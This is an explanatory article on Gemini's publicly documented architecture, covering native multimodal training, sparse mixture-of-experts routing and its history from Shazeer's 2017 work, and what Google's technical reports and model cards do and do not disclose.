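# Gemini's architecture as publicly described: native multimodality and sparse mixture-of-experts

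## What each Gemini document says about the model's design

Gemini is Google's family of frontier AI models. They accept text, images, audio and video, and most produce text. Google released version 1.0 in December 2023 and reached Gemini 4 in the autumn of 2026. Customers use the larger models through Google's apps or a programming interface, so outsiders cannot inspect their structure. Public knowledge of the design comes mostly from documents Google publishes.

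Google's documents repeatedly describe Gemini as "natively multimodal" and as a "sparse mixture-of-experts" (MoE) model. "Natively multimodal" is Google's term for a model that it trained jointly on text, images, audio and video from the start. A sparse MoE model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of input. Many other claims about Gemini's design are inferences from related research or reports by outsiders, and they deserve less weight.

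### Tokens, Transformers and parameters

A language model works on tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, or a vector or code that represents part of an image, sound or video. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Gemini 1.0 uses one named SentencePiece, and the Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023) reports that training it on a large sample of the whole training corpus improved the model. The model generates output one token at a time, adding each predicted token to the sequence before predicting the next.

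The network that makes these predictions is a Transformer decoder, a stack of layers with two main parts each. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to sum the values. If the weights over three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 0.7 times the first value plus 0.2 times the second plus 0.1 times the third. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax produces the weights. The formula leaves out the step in which a decoder blocks later tokens.

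The second part is a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately, without passing information between tokens. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

The entries of all these matrices are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the adjusting happens in pre-training, when the model predicts the next token across a very large body of data. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. A shorter stage, post-training, then teaches the model to follow instructions. Parameter counts roughly indicate a model's size and memory needs. The smallest Gemini 1.0 model has 1.8 billion parameters. Google stores each one in 4 bits for use on phones and similar devices, so together they take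 up about 0.9 gigabytes.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a sparse MoE, a small learned function called the router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, so most parameters are unused for that token. Google offers both designs in Gemma, its separate family of models that anyone can download. The *Gemma 4* announcement compares a dense model of 31 billion parameters with an MoE model of 26 billion that activates 3.8 billion, or about 15%, at a time. The two need similar amounts of memory, but the MoE model does roughly an eighth of the arithmetic per token. Google recommends the MoE model for speed, and the dense model for quality and as a base for further training. Google's architecture statements do not give both total and active parameter counts for any Gemini model discussed below.

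### Reports, cards and safety documents

How much a reader can learn about a Gemini version depends heavily on the type of document Google wrote for it. The 1.0 report and the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) are both technical reports, which are long papers on a model's design, training and test results. Both have a section headed "Model Architecture", although the later report's is only three paragraphs long.

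A model card is a short standard document on a model's inputs, outputs, data, tests and limits. Its "Architecture" field matters most here, followed by "Model dependencies", where Google states whether it built the model from an earlier one. The architecture field in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has three sentences. In the company's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) card and *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) card, the field contains little more than the name of another model and a reference to that model's card. Gemini Robotics ER 2 helps robots interpret their surroundings. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for a model that generates video, has its own architecture description. Google reserves the right to revise cards after publication. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists an update of 27 August 2026 for the Omni Flash card,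 which first appeared in May, so citations should include the card's version.

Safety reports cover dangerous capabilities and the protections against them, so they are the wrong place to look for a description of the network, even though they can be many times longer than model cards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, with long chapters on misuse (including biological weapons and cyberattacks) and on loss of control over the model. Its section on model training takes up about one page, within the chapter on safety mitigations.

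The main documents, in order of date, are these:

| Document | Date | What Google discloses of the architecture | What Google leaves to another document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Team, Gemini 1.0 report | December 2023 | Transformer decoders; context of 32k tokens; multi-query attention; joint training on text, images, audio and video; parameter counts for Nano only (1.8 and 3.25 billion) | Background on visual encoding, in earlier Google papers |
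| Google's Gemini 1.5 announcement | February 2024 | A new MoE architecture | Use of distillation for the smaller 1.5 models, mentioned in the 2.5 report |
| Gemini Team, Gemini 2.5 report | 2025 | Sparse MoE Transformers; native text, vision and audio input; unspecified gains in training stability | Workings of MoE layers, in eight cited papers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro card | November 2025 | Sparse MoE Transformer; native text, vision and audio input | The same eight papers, through links to the 2.5 report |
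| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Flash card | December 2025 | "Based on" Gemini 3 Pro | Architecture, in the 3 Pro card |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.5 Flash card | May 2026 | "Based on" Gemini 3 Flash | Architecture, in the 3 Flash card |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini Omni Flash card | May 2026 | Transformer; native text, vision, video and audio input; no mention of MoE | The Transformer itself, in the original 2017 paper |
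| Google DeepMind, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 card | July 2026 | "Based on" Gemini 3.5 Flash | Architecture, in the 3.5 Flash card |
| Gemini 4 Argon card | October 2026 | Sparse MoE label unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### How the description changed between versions

The 1.0 report names multi-query attention as one of the efficient mechanisms in use, which is the most specific architectural detail in the series. An ordinary attention layer has many "heads", which compute queries, keys and values in parallel, each with its own matrices. While the model writes an answer, it has to keep every head's keys and values for all earlier tokens in memory. With multi-query attention, the heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. In a layer with 32 heads (an illustrative number, since Google gives none for Gemini), this would cut the stored data to one thirty-second. The saving matters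 more for longer inputs, and Gemini 1.0's context of 32,000 tokens was long for 2023.

The Gemini 1.0 report also omits parameter counts for Ultra and Pro, the two larger sizes. The team chose the amount of training data for the largest models using a published method that balances data against model size for a given computing budget. A reader who knew the budget could use this method to estimate model size, but the report doesn't give the figures. The architecture section also doesn't describe Gemini 1.0 as either dense or sparse. It is reasonable to infer that it was dense because Google presented the MoE design as new two months later, but "new" could also have meant a new variety of MoE.

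Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024 as a model with a new MoE architecture. In the architecture section of the 2.5 report, the Gemini Team uses 1.5 as a point of comparison for performance, long inputs and distillation, but does not call it an MoE model. According to the same report, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted 1 million tokens and 1.5 Pro accepted 2 million, about 30 and 60 times the figure for 1.0. This increase can't be assumed to come from the MoE design, because the architecture section does not connect the two, and routing mainly affects the feed-forward part of a layer, while the computation needed for long inputs is largely in attention.

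The 2.5 report describes the 2.5 models as sparse MoE Transformers "with native multimodal support for text, vision, and audio inputs", and explains that sparsity separates a model's total capacity from the computation needed for each token. Large Transformers, especially sparse ones, can become unstable during training, with the prediction error jumping or failing to fall. Google reports considerable progress on this problem and a considerable boost in performance straight out of pre-training, but it names no method and does not measure the boost separately from the other changes. It gives similarly little detail about the "architectural changes" to vision processing, so an engineer could not reproduce either improvement from the text.

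The report gives more detail about distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single correct token. Storing one for every entry in the vocabulary would take a lot of space, so the team keeps only a limited number, k, for each position. Google says it trained the 2.5 models of Flash size and below this way, as well as the smaller models in the 1.5 series. A distilled model does not need to have the same architecture as its teacher.

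Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3 Pro's architecture in a model card instead of a technical report. The description repeats the 2.5 report's definition of a sparse MoE almost word for word, with the same eight citations. It again ends by crediting architectural developments for better performance, this time compared with "previous model families" instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google also states that 3 Pro is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". These statements place Gemini 3 Pro in the same broad class of designs as 2.5 and present it as a separately trained model, but they do not specify what Google changed in the network.

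The 2.5 report appears to be the latest Gemini technical report with an architecture section. A later one may exist, but none of the Gemini 3 cards in the table cites one for the design. Google has continued to write such reports for its downloadable models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes dense and MoE versions and gives their sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. It is good evidence of what Google's researchers know how to build, but it supports only inferences about Gemini.

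Omni Flash is an exception to the pattern because the May 2026 version of its card calls it a "transformer-based model" without the MoE label. The card also describes the model as a combination of Gemini's intelligence with Google's generative media models, so its design may well differ from that of the text-producing models. The missing label is only weak evidence that Omni Flash doesn't use experts, since an MoE Transformer is also a Transformer, and the card doesn't justify listing the model as dense.

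The Google executive Kavukcuoglu announced the first Gemini 4 model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on 30 September 2026 and opened it to general use on 13 October. Kavukcuoglu then presented the second in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) on 28 October and the third in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) on 18 November. Of these three models, only Argon has a card in Google DeepMind's index, which has entries up to 5 November. The architecture field of that card is the place to check whether Google still calls Gemini 4 a sparse MoE. Documents on earlier versions can't settle this, since a company can change the design between generations. Until a Google document on Gemini 4 confirms the label, "Gemini 4 is a sparse MoE" is an inference from Gemini 3 and should be marked as one.

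### Tracing one model through four cards

Because many cards refer to other cards, finding a recent model's design can take several steps. For example, in the architecture field of the card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, from July 2026, Google DeepMind writes that the model "is based on the Gemini 3.5 Flash" and refers the reader to that model's card. ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning, or reasoning about physical space and objects.) The 3.5 Flash card names Gemini 3 Flash as the basis and refers to the 3 Flash card, which names Gemini 3 Pro and refers to the 3 Pro card. The words "sparse mixture-of-experts" first appear in the 3 Pro card, the fourth document in the chain.

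*Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces 3.5 Flash back through 3 Flash to 3 Pro and lists 3.5 Flash's parameter count and architectural details as undisclosed. In the card for a newer model, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind gives 3.5 Flash as the basis, so the 3 Pro card is three models back.

Robotics-ER 2 is probably a sparse MoE, but Google has not said so directly, and the inference depends on the phrase "based on", which Google does not define in any of the four cards. It could mean that Google trained the finished network further, which would normally preserve the architecture. It could also mean that Google trained a smaller network to imitate the larger one, and the smaller network could have fewer experts or none. That is a real possibility for the step from 3 Pro to 3 Flash, given what the 2.5 report discloses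 about distillation in Flash-size models. In the 3 Flash card, Google DeepMind offers more information about "the model architecture for Gemini 3 Pro" but never states that 3 Flash shares it.

Some properties change between related models. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepts up to 1 million tokens of input, whereas Robotics-ER 2 accepts 128,000. Google also trained the robotics model on additional data for embodied reasoning. Google discloses each step of the lineage from Robotics-ER 2 back to 3 Pro, but Robotics-ER 2's sparse MoE design is still an inference.

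## How one model is trained on text, images, audio and video

Google's other standard label for Gemini, "natively multimodal", refers to joint training. It does not mean that pixels and sound waves go straight into the Transformer decoder. Many multimodal models have encoders, networks that turn an image or a sound into vectors the main model can read. El Abd and colleagues also call Google's open Gemma 4 family "natively multimodal", though four of its five sizes have encoders that Google kept frozen (unchanged) during pre-training.

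*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a "native" model learns from all kinds of data at once, without a pre-trained language model or vision encoder. Most of the Gemma 4 family would not qualify. Google has not disclosed enough about Gemini's image encoder to tell whether Gemini would.

### The path of an input through Gemini 1.0

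Suppose a user sends Gemini 1.0 a written question, a photograph and a voice recording. SentencePiece splits the question into tokens, and the model presumably looks up a learned vector for each one, since Transformers usually do. El Abd and colleagues report that Gemma 4 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.5, with a vocabulary of 262,000 entries.

For the photograph, Google discloses in *Gemini*, the 1.0 report, only that three of its earlier systems, Flamingo, CoCa and PaLI, inspired the visual encoding. A typical image encoder cuts a picture into small squares, turns each square into a vector and lets the vectors exchange information through attention. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 pixels, gives 16 × 16 = 256 vectors. (These sizes are illustrative, since Google gives none for Gemini 1.0.)

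The three earlier systems differ in what happens next. Flamingo feeds visual information into a language model through extra attention layers, while PaLI puts the image vectors in the same sequence as the text. CoCa is mainly a method for training an image encoder and a caption generator together. The phrase "inspired by" does not specify which of these parts Gemini kept. The 1.0 report includes a diagram of one sequence of text, image, audio and video tokens. This looks closest to PaLI, though that is an inference.

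The models encode a video as a sequence of frames, treating each frame like an image. Google says the models also accept images at different resolutions, which lets them use more computation on tasks that need fine detail.

The recording goes through the Universal Speech Model, an earlier Google speech system, which takes sound at 16 kHz (16,000 measurements per second) and produces vectors called features. Google says it uses features instead of a transcript because a transcript loses nuances of the sound. The use of this speech model is the clearest disclosed evidence that Gemini 1.0 had an encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) also lists Gemini among models with parallel encoders for sound and images, but it cites the 1.0 report, so it adds no independent evidence.

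All these vectors form one sequence, in the order the user arranged the text, pictures and sound. Attention works across the whole sequence, so a word that comes after the photograph can draw on any part of it.

According to the 1.0 report, Gemini 1.0 can produce images as discrete tokens, as well as text. In this technique, a separate network learns a fixed list of codes, each standing for a kind of image patch. The decoder predicts code numbers just as it predicts pieces of words, and another network turns the finished grid of codes into pixels. A 32-by-32 grid would take 1,024 tokens. This lets a model generate text and images the same way, but rounding each patch to the nearest code loses some detail.

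### Streaming audio and longer videos in Gemini 2.5

The Gemini Team reports in *Gemini 2.5* that it adopted causal audio representations, in which each vector depends only on the sound up to that moment. The model can therefore process speech while the user is still talking. An encoder that also uses later sound has to wait for it, which delays the reply. Google says causal representations also allow the model to stream speech out. The team trained the 2.5 models to generate speech as well as understand it, and initially offered speech generation as a preview.

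The team changed the models' vision processing in ways it did not explain, and also trained them to perform competitively with 66 visual tokens per video frame instead of 258. As a result, a context of 1 million tokens holds about 3 hours of video instead of about 1 hour.

These figures are enough to estimate how fast Gemini 2.5 samples a video. Let f be the number of frames per second and a the number of audio tokens per second. One hour has 3,600 seconds and three hours have 10,800, so:

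- 258f + a ≈ 1,000,000 / 3,600 ≈ 278
- 66f + a ≈ 1,000,000 / 10,800 ≈ 93

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 192f ≈ 185, so f is about 0.96 and a is about 29. Google rounded the hours, so the true rates are probably rounder numbers. One frame and 32 audio tokens per second would fit well:

| Visual tokens per frame | Tokens per second of video, with audio | Video in 1,000,000 tokens |
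|---|---|---|
| 258 | 290 | about 57 minutes |
| 66 | 98 | about 2.8 hours |

The tokens per frame and approximate hours are disclosed, but the sampling rates here are inferred. The calculation also leaves no tokens for the user's question or the model's answer.

At one frame per second, the model receives no picture of anything that happens entirely between two frames. The Gemini Team reports that 2.5 Pro could consistently recall a one-second event from a 46-minute video. At the higher setting, such a video would fill about 800,000 tokens, with the event in roughly one of its 2,760 frames. This is a demanding test of retrieval, but it doesn't show how well the model follows fast motion.

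The 66-token setting also captures less detail. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 model card recommends small token budgets for video and large ones for reading documents or small text. The same trade-off probably applies to Gemini, where the 66-token option is called "low media resolution" in the programming interface.

### Three ways to build a multimodal model

A developer has to decide when images and sound enter training and whether an encoder processes them before the decoder. Researchers use "early fusion" and "late fusion" for both decisions, so papers can seem to contradict each other when they report tests of different things.

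The usual approach, as Harwath and colleagues describe it, is to join a trained encoder to a trained language model with a small connector network, then train the combination further. This reuses two expensive networks and needs relatively few new examples. However, the language model forms its internal representations before it receives any images, and further training on short captions can make it worse at handling text.

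Joint training from the start avoids this order, but the developer can no longer begin from a finished language model and has to get the data mixture right before the most expensive run begins. The Gemini Team says it chose its mixtures by experimenting on smaller models and changed the proportions during training, giving more weight to "domain-relevant data" towards the end. The 1.0 report gives no percentages for text, images, audio or video.

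The third option is to drop the encoders. In *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, Lacombe and Martins (2026) announced an open model without encoders on 3 June 2026. Google trained it from scratch, according to El Abd and colleagues. The model cuts an image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels, and one matrix multiplication turns each square into a vector of the size the decoder uses. The model also adds information about each square's position. The image module has 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million for the encoder in the larger Gemma 4 models. For audio, the model cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 measurements and projects each chunk in the same way.

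Google DeepMind says in the Gemma card that it uses this design because the model responds faster to images and sound, and because developers can fine-tune all of it in one pass. Like the rest of the Gemma family, Gemma 4 12B does not show how Gemini is built.

A model without an encoder still has to encode its inputs, and the early layers of Gemma 4 12B learned to do this, even though its design allows text, images and sound to interact from the first layer. When Harwath and colleagues gave the model the same recordings with different texts and pictures, the audio vectors changed little in the first 12 of its 48 layers. The researchers then processed text, images and sound separately up to a chosen layer, joined them there, and tested the model on 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a recording. Accuracy stayed near the normal 40.4% when they joined the inputs by layer 12, and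 fell towards the 25% expected from guessing when they joined them much later.

These learned encoders can be weaker than dedicated ones. Harwath and colleagues cite a test by the blogger James Ding in which Gemma 4 12B got 23.9% of words wrong on a collection of English speech, while the two smallest Gemma 4 models, which have audio encoders, got 11.8% and 11.1% wrong. But on a multilingual speech test, Google's Gemma card lists a lower error rate for the 12B model (6.9%) than for the smaller two (8% and 9%), although the 12B figure leaves out Chinese. The 12B model is also much larger, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the encoder.

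### Whether joint training helps

In the 1.0 report, the Gemini Team asks whether joint training can produce a model that is strong in every domain, even against systems built for a single one. The team answers yes because Gemini Ultra set records on 30 of 32 benchmarks, including all 20 multimodal ones. These records are good evidence that joint training is compatible with strong results, but they can't show that it caused them, because the competing models also differed in size, data and computing budget. A controlled test would train two models with the same resources and change only when images are introduced or whether the model has an encoder.

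Shukor and colleagues, mostly at Apple, ran a large test of encoders of this kind. They trained 457 models from scratch on text and images, most with between 300 million and 4 billion active parameters. Some models had a vision encoder, a design the researchers called late fusion, and others took in image patches through a single linear layer, which they called early fusion. The researchers measured each model's loss, its average prediction error on data it had not trained on.

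Models with and without an encoder improved at almost the same rate as the computing budget grew. Loss was proportional to the budget raised to the power −0.049, so ten times the computation lowered it by about 11%. Models without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes, used less memory and trained faster. After further training on instructions, the 1.5-billion-parameter version without an encoder averaged 47.6% on questions about images, compared with 46.8% for the version with one.

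This result reveals little about the usual approach, which uses a pre-trained encoder, because training an encoder from scratch removes its main advantage. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared encoder-free models with models that had a pre-trained encoder. The two performed almost identically on text. On multimodal data, the encoder-free models were behind at every compute budget tested, and at the largest budget they needed about 1.6 times the computation to reach the same loss. The gap shrank as the budget grew, and the researchers extrapolate that it will close at around 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, well below the budgets of recent flagship models. They expect the gap to persist to much larger budgets for captions and for reading text in images than for science questions.

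Google's "natively multimodal" label concerns when images enter training. Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, trained models on 1 trillion tokens and varied how much of the run was text only before images were added. The later images were added, the worse most visual abilities were. But the models given images later also had less visual data, about 100 billion tokens in the most extreme case, compared with 500 billion for the model that had images from the start. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

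The same researchers also compared joint training with training on text, image understanding and image generation in separate stages, keeping the overall data mixture fixed. Joint training did better on visual tasks than all six possible orders of the stages, even when the staged runs repeated some earlier data. This is stronger evidence for joint training, although strictly staged training is a weak baseline because models forget earlier material.

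Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, held the total amounts of text and captions constant and changed only the schedule. These are the results for their models with 1 billion parameters, all of which used a pre-trained image encoder:

| Schedule | Text loss | Caption loss | Score on GQA, a visual question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the start | 3.03 | 0.97 | 41.3% |
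| Images late, mixed with some text | 3.16 | 0.90 | 41.6% |
| All text first, then captions only | 5.85 | 0.87 | 42.1% |

Introducing images early in training protected the model's performance on text, while introducing them late improved its prediction of captions. This advantage shrank in larger models and did not consistently carry over to visual question tests, so Liew and colleagues prefer an early start. Their data do not support the broader claim that introducing images early makes a model better at vision when the amount of data is equal.

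Joint training can also reduce text performance somewhat. Han and colleagues found that adding ordinary photographs made text prediction slightly worse than training on text alone, whereas adding text improved every visual ability they tested. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, however, Tong and colleagues (2026) report that visual and language data complement each other in models trained from scratch.

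The experiments make joint training a reasonable choice for a company that can afford a full pre-training run, mainly because it preserves text ability while the model learns to use images. They don't establish how much Gemini gained from it. None of the controlled comparisons included audio, and all used models far smaller than today's frontier systems.

### From the 2023 description to working products

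The Gemini 1.0 report, published in December 2023, presents image output as something the models can do, but the 2.5 report lists only text output for Gemini 1.5. Google didn't release native image generation until March 2025, in an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. This version let users edit a picture over several turns of conversation or ask for text and images in one answer. The 2.5 report doesn't specify whether it still used discrete image tokens.

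In Google's launch video for Gemini 1.0, the model appeared to talk with a person in real time while watching them draw and handle objects. After Bloomberg questioned the video, Google confirmed that its staff had used written prompts and still frames from the footage. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, replied that the prompts and outputs were real but shortened, and that the video illustrated what such an experience could look like. The video was therefore evidence that Gemini could interpret selected images, but not that it could follow live video and speech.

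Joel Zhang, an independent developer, later had Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*. According to the 2.5 report, the model struggled to use the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen, so Zhang's software took information from the game's memory and supplied it as text. When Zhang removed the images during one part of the game, the model played about as well. It eventually finished the game, but that is little evidence of how well it handles images. The model scored 82% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, so good results on photographs and diagrams evidently do not guarantee that a model can use a small, low-resolution game screen.

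Gemini Omni extended the range of outputs in 2026. The May version of the Omni Flash model card lists text, images, audio and video as inputs, and video with sound as the output. Users can edit a video by describing changes in conversation. Google presents the model as a step towards creating "anything from any input", starting with video.

The card lists three remaining difficulties: consistency across edits, complex motion and accurate text within the picture. Omni Flash can change what a person in a video says, but Google restricted this at launch while it studied how to offer it safely. Google doesn't explain in the card how the model generates frames, so the model may or may not use the discrete image tokens described in the 1.0 report.

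## How a sparse mixture-of-experts layer works, and what it owes to Noam Shazeer

In what Google calls a "sparse mixture-of-experts" (MoE) model, an MoE layer replaces the Transformer's single feed-forward network with parallel sub-networks called experts. Attention works as before.

Researchers have combined expert networks since 1991. The sparse version in today's language models goes back largely to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* by Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017). Noam Shazeer, the first author, was then in the Google Brain research group and later became a co-lead of Gemini.

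### One token's path through the layer

Shazeer and colleagues write the layer's output as:

y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert. Most of the weights are exactly zero, and the computer skips every expert whose weight is zero. The layer works in five steps:

1. The router multiplies x by a small learned matrix to get one score per expert.
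2. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to minus infinity.
3. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The rejected experts get a weight of zero.
4. The k chosen experts process x.
5. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The router keeps the 2 and the 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. The output is 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x). The third and fourth experts do nothing for this token, though the router may choose them for the next one.

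The 2017 router also adds random noise to the scores before it chooses:

H(x)ᵢ = (x·W_g)ᵢ + ε · softplus((x·W_noise)ᵢ)

The first term is the ordinary score. In the second, ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and the softplus function keeps the scale of the noise positive. The full gate is G(x) = softmax(KeepTopK(H(x), k)). If noise lowers the second score in the example to 0.4 and raises the third to 0.5, the third expert gets the token instead of the second. The noise therefore gives experts with slightly lower scores some training. It also lets the training program estimate each expert's load as a smooth quantity, which it can adjust gradually.

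The router and the experts learn together. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, and the specialties that emerge can be narrow. In a translation model, Shazeer and colleagues found one expert that handled the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a central", and another that handled words about speed.

Shazeer and his colleagues placed their MoE layer between two LSTM layers, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. They measured the results in perplexity, a form of prediction error. A perplexity of 30 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. With roughly the same arithmetic per word, a model with 4,096 experts had a perplexity about 24% lower than models without sparsity. On a larger dataset of 100 billion words of news, perplexity kept falling as the number of experts grew to 65,536, then rose slightly at 131,072, possibly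 because the layer had become too sparse.

### From GShard to GLaM

In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) brought the design into the Transformer, replacing every other feed-forward layer with an MoE layer and spreading the experts over many chips. Increasing the parameters 16-fold, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion, increased training time only 3.6-fold, from 6 to 22 core-years (one core-year is a single processor core running for a year). Their best dense model had 2.3 billion parameters, took about 235 core-years to train and translated less well.

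In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues conjectured that a router must choose at least two experts in order to learn. In their formula, a single surviving score always gets a softmax weight of 1, so training gets no useful signal about that score. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) avoided this problem by applying softmax to all the scores before choosing an expert. In the example with four experts, the winner's weight is then 7.39/11.48 = 0.64, and it changes with the scores. The router can therefore learn with k = 1, which also reduces computation and communication between chips.

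*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applied MoE to a general language model on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3. Training GLaM took a third of the energy that training GPT-3 did, but sparsity does not explain all of the saving, because the two models also differed in hardware and training data.

| Work | Total parameters | k | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 | Up to 137 billion | Usually 4 | Much lower perplexity for similar arithmetic per word |
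| Lepikhin and colleagues, 2020 | 600 billion | 2 at most | Translation from 100 languages into English, trained in 4 days on 2,048 TPU cores |
| Fedus and colleagues, 2021 | Over 1 trillion | 1 | Pre-training 4 times as fast as a large dense model, T5-XXL |
| Du and colleagues, 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 2 | Better overall results than GPT-3 on 29 language tasks, with half the arithmetic per answer |

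The cleanest evidence that sparsity itself helps is a smaller test by Fedus and colleagues, who gave a dense model and a sparse 64-expert model the same hardware and the same arithmetic per token. The sparse model reached the dense model's quality in one-seventh the time. It was also 2.5 times as fast as a larger dense model that did 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token. These comparisons don't account for the extra memory the sparse model needs.

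### How routing fails

Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training and improve, so the router sends them even more tokens, while the others learn little. In a 256-expert model that Shazeer and colleagues trained without a correction, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load.

Their remedy was to add a penalty for imbalance, called a balancing loss, to the prediction error. They first add up the weights each expert receives over a batch and call the total its importance. The penalty is:

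L = w · CV(importance)²

CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If two experts have importances of 30 and 10, the mean is 20, the standard deviation is 10 and the penalty is 0.25w. If both have importances of 20, the penalty is zero. Experts with equal importance can still do unequal amounts of work, since one may get a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones, so a second penalty evens out the estimated number of tokens each expert receives. With both penalties, the busiest expert's load fell to 1.14 times the average, and perplexity improved from 39.8 to 35.6.

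Even a well-trained router will not split every batch equally, and this causes problems on chips that need to know in advance how much data each expert will receive. Engineers therefore set a fixed number of places per expert:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

For 1,024 tokens, 8 experts, k = 1 and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 1,024/8 × 1.25 = 160 places. If the router sends 200 tokens to one expert, 40 of them do not fit. These "dropped" tokens stay in the text but skip the expert and continue to the next layer with the vectors they already had. Fedus and colleagues typically kept the drop rate below 1%. The layer in this example already reserves 1,280 places for 1,024 tokens, and a higher capacity factor would drop fewer tokens but waste more memory and computation on empty places.

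A capacity limit can also make the layer process a token differently depending on which other tokens are in its batch. Google has not disclosed whether any Gemini model has such a limit.

Training can also become unstable, partly because a tiny change in a score can switch a token to a different expert. Fedus and colleagues trained a 32-expert model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory and time but rounds heavily. The run diverged, meaning that the prediction error grew out of control. Using 32-bit numbers inside the router only made training as stable as it was in full 32-bit, while keeping the speed of bfloat16 (1,390 examples per second, compared with 1,160 in full 32-bit). Starting the network with smaller random parameters also helped, and made repeated runs far more alike.

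The remaining problem is memory, because the next token may need any of the experts and the machine has to keep all of them available. El Abd and colleagues report that the parameters of Google's open MoE model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, take up 52 gigabytes at 16 bits each, although one token uses only 7.6 gigabytes of them. The dense 12-billion-parameter Gemma model needs 24 gigabytes, so the MoE model takes more than twice the memory while using about a third as many parameters per token.

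### Gemma 4 26B A4B as an open example

Gemma 4 26B A4B has 25.2 billion total parameters and 3.8 billion active ones. (The "26B" in the name probably includes the image encoder, which has another 550 million.) In its MoE layers, the router chooses 8 of 128 experts, and one additional shared expert processes every token.

Each token uses eight of 128 experts, or about 6%, but 15% of the parameters are active because every token also uses the attention matrices, the shared expert and other common parts. The published counts let us estimate the size of an expert. El Abd and colleagues list 24.5 billion parameters without the embeddings and the image encoder, and 2.8 billion of these are active. The other 21.7 billion must belong to the 120 experts per layer that a token skips. Dividing by 120 experts and 30 layers gives about 6 million parameters per expert, assuming that every layer has experts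 of the same size.

The model's test results depend heavily on the task:

| Test | 12B, dense | 26B A4B, MoE | 31B, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 77.2 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 77.5 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| MRCR v2 (finding details in 128,000 tokens) | 43.4 | 44.1 | 66.4 |
| Terminal Bench Hard (computer tasks) | 18.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 |

In mathematics, the MoE model nearly matches a dense model with eight times as many active parameters. On long inputs and computer tasks, it is closer to the 12B model. Because the result varies by task, a single ratio such as "equivalent to a dense model of size X" can mislead. The three models differ in other ways too, so the table can't show that sparsity caused this pattern.

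The router's choice of experts evidently matters far more than the exact weights it gives them. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that Gemma's perplexity rose by 34% when the researchers kept the eight chosen experts but weighted them equally. When they chose the experts at random, it rose by 2,436%, to about 25 times its normal level.

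Balancing can also go too far and spread tokens so evenly that the router hardly distinguishes between experts. According to *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026), Gemma 4 26B A4B does not have this problem. The researchers also removed a quarter of its experts, which would save memory. The model then scored about 66% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with one method of selecting the experts to remove and about 56% with another, so some experts are more expendable than others.

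None of these figures necessarily applies to Gemini. Gemma has to fit on hardware that its users own, whereas Google runs the larger Gemini models in data centres and can spread experts over many chips. That could favour more experts, larger experts or a different k.

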